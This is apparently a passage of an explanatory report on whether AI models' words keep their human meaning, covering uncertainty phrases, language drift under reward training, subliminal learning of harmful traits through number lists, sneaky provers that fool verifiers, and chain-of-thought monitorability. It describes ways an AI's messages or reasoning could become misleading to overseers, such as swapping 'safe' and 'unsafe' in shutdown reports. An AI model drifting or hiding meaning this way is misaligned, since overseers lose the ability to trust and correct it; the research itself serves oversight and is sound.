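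Earlier studies found a similar mixture of agreement and difference. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared 15 answers per expression from GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. The two differed significantly on 12 of 17 expressions. Their medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but identical for "almost certain" and "about even". In *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (2023), people and GPT-4 estimated the probabilities that 23 phrases conveyed in investment and medical advice. GPT-4's estimates were at least as close to people's estimates as those were to one another. An average difference between people and a model can therefore be real but smaller than the difference between two people.

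Changing languages can widen the mismatch. When Tang and colleagues switched GPT-4 from English to Chinese, its median estimate for "we doubt" moved by 40 points. One possible reason is that the usual Chinese verb for doubting, *huáiyí*, can also mean suspecting that something is true, and only the context shows which meaning applies.

Most of these tests use isolated words or short, neutral sentences, but an AI's reports are about things it already has information about. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they believed. People showed the same bias much more weakly. An AI that passes on a colleague's "unlikely" could therefore mix its own opinion with the colleague's.

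### An illustration: "probably safe"

This example is invented, except for the human readings of the two phrases. An AI is partway through an update, and an engineer can let it continue or shut it down. Continuing gains 1 if the update is safe and loses 3 if it isn't, while shutting down yields 0. If p is the probability that the update is safe, continuing is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, so the engineer should let the AI continue only if p is above 75%.

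Suppose the engineer takes "probably" to mean 70% and "unlikely" to mean 20%, the medians in the survey above. Suppose also that the AI's estimates are accurate, but it uses "probably" to mean 80% and "unlikely" to mean 30%.

| AI's report | Chance of safety the engineer infers | Engineer's decision | Actual chance of safety | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The update is probably safe" | 70% | Shut down | 80% | Continue |
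| "The update is unlikely to fail" | 80% | Continue | 70% | Shut down |

The same bias in the AI's vocabulary makes the engineer too cautious when it understates a high chance of safety and too trusting when it understates a chance of failure. Each mistake causes an average loss of 0.2. Any gap above five points would reverse both decisions, and the models in the study by Petridis and colleagues averaged about five points above people across "likely" and "unlikely".

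Differences between engineers also matter. If people's readings of "probably" follow a bell curve centered on 70% with a standard deviation of 13 points, about a third of engineers would take it to mean more than 75% and let the AI continue. An AI that wrote "80%" would avoid both problems, though the number would still mislead the engineer if the AI's estimate was wrong.

### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

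Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use phrases such as "very likely". They collected human readings of 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings for each. They then prompted models to express uncertainty in their answers to questions, and fitted a score to each expression to best predict whether the answers were right. The table shows some scores for GPT-4o on a set of science questions.

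| Expression | Human reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The score of 0 for "likely" probably reflects a small number of examples, since the fitting used only 300 questions from each set. Still, the gap for "very likely" is large. With the payoffs in the illustration, an engineer who gave "very likely safe" the probability people give it would expect to gain about 0.4 by continuing. If the phrase was right only 36% of the time, continuing would lose almost 1.6 on average.

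GPT-4o seems to interpret words like "very likely" much as people do, but to apply them to answers that are too often wrong to justify them. It was among the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, and its round-trip error was only about 7 points, so the 36% figure for "very likely" shouldn't be read as the model's definition of the phrase. A better dictionary wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault lies in the model's reports about its own reliability.

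Giving the confidence phrases their human meanings usually helps somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Duan and colleagues measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means that wrong answers tend to carry more confidence. Human readings scored significantly above 0.5 in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they scored 0.41, so a reader would have done better to ignore the phrases. The fitted scores raised this to about 0.6. This resembles the fitted receiver in *Truthful AI Advisors*, which learned from examples to correct for a sender's exaggeration.

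People have trouble judging a model's reliability from its explanations too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the United States read a model's explanation of an answer and then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most knew too little about the subjects to check the answers themselves. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which the participants couldn't see. The table uses the same measure as before, for participants who read the models' ordinary explanations.

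| Model | Internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about their own reliability, but their explanations conveyed little of it. These are old models, and newer ones may explain themselves better.

In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' trust rose at each step, as one would hope. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged more accurately whether the model's answers were right. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate than before, perhaps because they could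 tell when to doubt the model but didn't know the right answer themselves.

Matching a model's words to its confidence helps only as far as that confidence is informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, regardless of how researchers elicited the confidence. In one of its examples, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce the error rate to 5%. An engineer who wanted an error rate that low in an AI's safety reports would have to accept many unnecessary shutdowns.

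All these studies compare a model's confidence with an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for a model's report of its aims or its reasons for an action. An AI might interpret and respond to "I have no objection to being shut down" as people do, and the sentence might still be inaccurate when the AI says it about itself. The evidence is therefore good on whether models use common words as people do, and thinner on whether they respond to them as people do. The evidence on models' reports about themselves covers little beyond their confidence in answers that somebody can check.

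### Messages between models

Language models can also develop conventions that their training text doesn't contain. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had copies of a model play a naming game in groups of 24 or more. In each round, two copies each picked a name from a list and gained points if they picked the same one. Each copy had access only to its own recent rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

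The groups still settled on a single name. They chose some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A large enough committed minority could also switch a group from one name to another. New codes can therefore form on top of the English that agents inherit, and an engineer who read the messages later would recognise the name but not what it had come to stand for, like the newcomer who had never heard of Uday Rao.

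Two studies from 2026 tested whether cheap talk changes how models play. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both agents in a pair ran on the same small model, and in some games they sent each other one sentence before each round. The researchers measured how far the average rate of cooperation strayed from a smooth trend. For Qwen 2.5, in a version of the game about business, messages reduced this distance from 0.41 to less than 0.01. Messages steadied cooperation in most combinations of model and story.

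In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) counted how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next. They did this because the average rate of cooperation can stay steady even when every agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, as long as half cooperate while the other half defect. They tested 96 combinations of four models, four games and six stories. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Switching fell significantly in 71 combinations and rose significantly in five, all of which used a social or team story.

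Much of the improvement came from two models that played oddly without messages. Qwen and Granite switched actions more than 90% of the time, although an agent that chose at random in every round would switch at most half the time on average. In the game Harmony, one action is best whatever the partner does, yet in 591 of 600 pairs both Qwen agents switched actions every round. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

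Less switching doesn't show that the agents understood each other. Two agents that ignored every message and always chose the same action would count as perfectly stable. Lorè and colleagues found better evidence inside the models. In Qwen and Falcon, a pattern of internal activity distinguished messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. When they removed this pattern while the agents chose their actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching increased. This suggests that the messages' content affected play, which is a form of the positive listening that Lowe and colleagues look for. It doesn't show whether the receiver understood a message as a person would. Since each agent played with a copy of itself, the results also don't show how different models would understand each other.

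### Text that affects one model and not another

Text can change a model in ways that have nothing to do with what the text means to people. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

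The same thing happened with harmful traits. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with such traits sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different original models. It also disappeared when a model read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. The numbers are therefore not a secret language that models in general understand, and the effect doesn't require the teacher to intend anything by them or the student to interpret them.

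A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' proof explains why the starting point matters. Let θ stand for the original model's parameters and θ + d for the teacher's, where d is a small change. On any given prompt, this change shifts the model's outputs by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Now let a student start at θ and take a small training step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The step is a positive multiple of JᵀJd, and its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to

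dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves the student towards it. This holds even if the prompt is only a request for numbers and the teacher's change was about owls. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the guarantee fails.

An overseer can understand every number in such a list and still not know what training on it would do. Checking the text for meaning is a reasonable safeguard when one AI reports to a person or sends a message to another AI. But when one AI's output becomes training data for another, the overseer also needs to know whether the two started from the same parameters.

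## How further training changes what an AI's words mean, and how to limit it

Language models start with the vocabulary people use, but developers usually then train them by rewarding results, such as a correct answer or a completed task. During this stage, a model can start using familiar words in new ways, which researchers call *language drift*.

### Why the reward can't detect the change

Suppose developers train the server AI alongside a second network that stands in for the engineer, because practising with people would be slow. Both networks get a reward of 1 when the second one installs a safe update or blocks an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. As in the lantern game, if both networks swap the meanings of "safe" and "unsafe", they earn the same reward in every state. The reward therefore doesn't favour the English code over the reversed one.

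Neither network could make this swap alone without losing reward. But English has spare words, which let a code change in stages without any loss of reward. Suppose the AI never says "pending" at first. Its partner's response to "pending" then has no effect on the reward and can change freely. Once the partner happens to block updates marked "pending", the AI can use that word for unsafe updates, which leaves "unsafe" as the spare word. The last column below assumes that half of all updates are safe. It shows how often a person would be right if they read the words as English and blocked anything marked "pending".

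| Stage | AI's word for a safe update | AI's word for an unsafe update | Trained partner is right | English reader is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "safe" | "unsafe" | 100% | 100% |
| Partner blocks on "pending", and the AI adopts it | "safe" | "pending" | 100% | 100% |
| Partner installs on "unsafe", and the AI adopts it | "unsafe" | "pending" | 100% | 50% |
| Partner blocks on "safe", and the AI adopts it | "unsafe" | "safe" | 100% | 0% |

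The reward neither favors nor penalizes this change, so chance or a slight preference for shorter messages could determine how the networks end up using words. A human partner would keep the words' meanings stable by continuing to read them as English.

The same problem arises when a model writes only for itself. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that if the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing limits how far this text can move from human language. Training a model to imitate examples does impose a limit, because the examples don't change.

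### Negotiators and translators

Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues reported an early case of drift in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each person valued differently. They trained networks to imitate these conversations and then to win points by negotiating with each other.

When both networks kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore froze one network and trained the other against it, adding a round of imitating human conversations after every four rounds of training to score points. The trained network's average score against a network that only imitated people rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Its language moved only a little further from people's, with its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rising from 5.47 to 5.86.

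Against people, though, its average score was 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the imitator, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues attribute this more to hard bargaining than to language. But the use of one word did change. A version of the network that also planned ahead sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, messages that began this way usually ended the negotiation, so the network may have learned that "Deal" made its offers more likely to succeed.

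Researchers can measure drift more exactly in translation, because they can compare a message with a correct version. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), one network translated French captions into English and a second translated the English into German. Both had already learned to translate, and further training rewarded them only for the German translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which rate from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference version.

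| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks, rewarded for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus rewards for plausible English and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The German score rose by eight points, while the English score fell by more than half. Freezing the first network prevented drift completely, but the German score was about two points lower.

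The reward for plausible English came from a separate language model that scored how likely each sentence was. This model can't detect a change of meaning, because "the update is safe" and "the update is unsafe" are equally good English. Lee and colleagues give the example of two networks communicating "2 elephants and 1 lion". Without constraints, the message might be "floopy globber", and with a reward for plausible English it might be "democracy is a political system". The researchers therefore added a program that scored how well each English caption matched its photograph, which ties the words to something outside the two networks.

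Each addition improved the German in this game, so the networks' private code was apparently not very good.

### Penalties, human text and imitation

Developers often also subtract a penalty from the reward when a model departs from its original version. The penalty is β × D, where β is a weight and D is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the text that the new model writes. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to that text. Suppose the original model would call a safe update "unsafe" only 1% of the time. A new model that always does so has D = ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Unlike a reward for plausible English, this penalty depends on the state (here, whether the update is safe), so it can penalize a model for swapping "safe" and "unsafe".

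With β = 0.01, the penalty for the swap is 0.046. That is enough to decide between two codes with the same reward, but not to prevent a change that raises the success rate by five percentage points. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's solutions to maths problems became largely unintelligible despite a small penalty of this kind. A stronger penalty may hurt performance. According to Sullivan and Koller, DeepSeek found that a penalty for mixing languages made one of its models more readable but worse at its tasks.

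Another remedy is to keep training the AI to imitate human text while training it for reward. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the translation game. When human text had a low weight, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English still drifted. Higher weights stopped the drift, but at the highest weight tested, the German ended 3.6 points below what the paper's own method achieved.

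Their method, *seeded iterated learning*, needs no human text after the initial training. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Copy the current sender and receiver (the "students") to make "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together for reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages, and train the student sender to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Train the student receiver to understand the student sender, then start again.

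The idea is that a student with little time to learn picks up the regular parts of a teacher's language and misses its oddities. In most cycles the student's English was indeed more plausible than its teacher's. The German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score stayed at its original level, whereas training for reward alone had raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2.

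This method therefore did not reduce task performance. It filters out irregular drift, but it would not filter out a consistent swap of "safe" and "unsafe", which would be as easy to imitate as the original usage. Lu and colleagues still saw drift in rare words, and the captions' meaning did not improve on a test that matched them to photographs.

In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in both approaches. Training on human text alongside reward could collapse in its later stages, while seeded iterated learning left the networks worse at predicting human text. They combined the two approaches to reduce both problems.

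### Writing for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that a much weaker model could check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually stopped making sense to readers. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) states that people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

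Each round of the alternative has two phases. First, a small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Then a large *prover* trains in two roles, with its instructions specifying which to play. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. The next verifier also trains on these solutions, so the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers stop working.

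By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model did, and people could check its solutions as well as they could check the original model's. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. It may have helped that every verifier started again from the same original model, so the prover never had a single partner to develop a private code with.

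OpenAI says the method kept only half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% with the method and 80% without it.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's original training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth as much, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read.

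Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, a "translator", rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On their maths problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They suspect that the original method did badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

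Training rewards this kind of translator for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, not for reporting how the solver reached it. An engineer could use the translator to check an argument that an update is unsafe, but could not rely on it to learn why the AI wanted the update.

### Whether current models' reasoning stays readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores the reasoning of five models on difficult questions. *Legibility* measures whether a person could follow the text, and *coverage* measures whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the scores and considered only questions the models had answered correctly.

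| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The scores fell sharply when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps, so the scoring can detect obvious damage. However, the models are all from 2025, and a sentence may stay readable even though its meaning has changed. For example, a model that used "unsafe" for safe updates could still get the top score for legibility.

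Sullivan and Koller used a stricter test, in which a reader tries to guess a model's answer from part of its reasoning without seeing the question. They trained three small models on grade-school maths in two ways, by having them imitate written solutions and by rewarding them for correct answers, and repeated each run five times. The readers were either three other language models or models of the same type from separate runs. In the last two columns, a negative number means reward training made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did.

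| Model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reward training | Difference for other models | Difference for separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The results were similar when the researchers compared versions with nearly equal accuracy. The Llama and Gemma runs seem to have drifted in different directions, since even models with the same training had trouble following one another. Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning new kinds of task, which would make it worst in the most advanced models. That is plausible but not established, since the study covered only three small models and one set of problems.

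*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that training for reward changes a model's choice of words in its reasoning much less than imitation does. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because the paper measures distance from the original model, not from human language. A model that learns to copy people's solutions may change a great deal and remain easy to read. Small changes in wording can also matter, as when "safe" becomes "unsafe".

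Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure of drift counts answers as well as reasoning, so this doesn't show that readable reasoning must be less accurate. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. Counting only answers, a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14, one that is wrong 0.01% of the time has a drift of 0.60, and drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They reply that if a model gave correct answers after the mistaken reasoning typical of people, that reasoning would have changed its meaning. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that people can follow even though they rarely produce it.

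Reports on some leading models are less reassuring than the DeepMind scores. Comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quote the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. They also quote OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that 0.55% of the units of text in the model's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a translator could recover much of their meaning.

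The commenters disagree about whether drift is the normal result of training for reward. One argues that o3 is an exception, since models from many other companies, some of them more capable, reason in nearly ordinary English. Another replies that those companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable. The second commenter also reports that o3's repeated nonsense words came mostly from later safety training, but that its words had already begun to change meaning while it was learning to solve problems.

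Researchers can't easily settle this by studying the available models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that in some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the programs that assigned rewards had access to the models' reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If such a model reasons in clear English, it may be because doing so earned it more reward.

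### Testing a shutdown message

Suppose an AI can send an engineer the message "Shut me down, this update is unsafe". To test whether the message keeps its meaning, testers need cases where they know the right decision but the listener doesn't. They could plant faults in some updates and leave others sound, then let the AI inspect them as it normally would. About half the updates should be faulty, even if faults are rare in practice, because otherwise a listener could score well by ignoring the AI.

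The listeners should be people who have never worked with this AI. They should see only its message and decide whether to let the update continue. An engineer who has used the AI for months may have learned its private code, and a network trained with it almost certainly has. If that network still makes the right decisions but new listeners don't, the AI's words have changed meaning. If both do badly, the AI may instead have become worse at finding faults.

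To be 95% confident that listeners misread fewer than 1% of shutdown messages, testers would need 299 independent trials without an error, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. They should run the same test before further training, to get a baseline, and again after each round.

Researchers have tried most of these parts, but on other tasks:

| Study | Listeners | Known right answer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
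| Lewis and colleagues | People negotiating with the network | Value of each item | After training |
| Lu and colleagues | None; comparison with correct English | Reference translations | Throughout training |
| Kirchner and colleagues | People with 45 seconds per solution | Maths answers | Several stages of training |
| Emmons and colleagues | A language model | Answers to difficult questions | Once; proposed as a check before release |
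| Sullivan and Koller | Other models, including separate runs | The model's own answer | After training |

None of these studies tested a warning about something only the AI could see, or a request to be shut down. Kirchner and colleagues came closest, because they used people, known answers and several stages of training. But their checkers judged whether a solution was correct, which the checkers could in principle work out for themselves.

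Repeating the test matters even if a remedy has worked so far. When Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning partway through and continued training on reward alone, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving.
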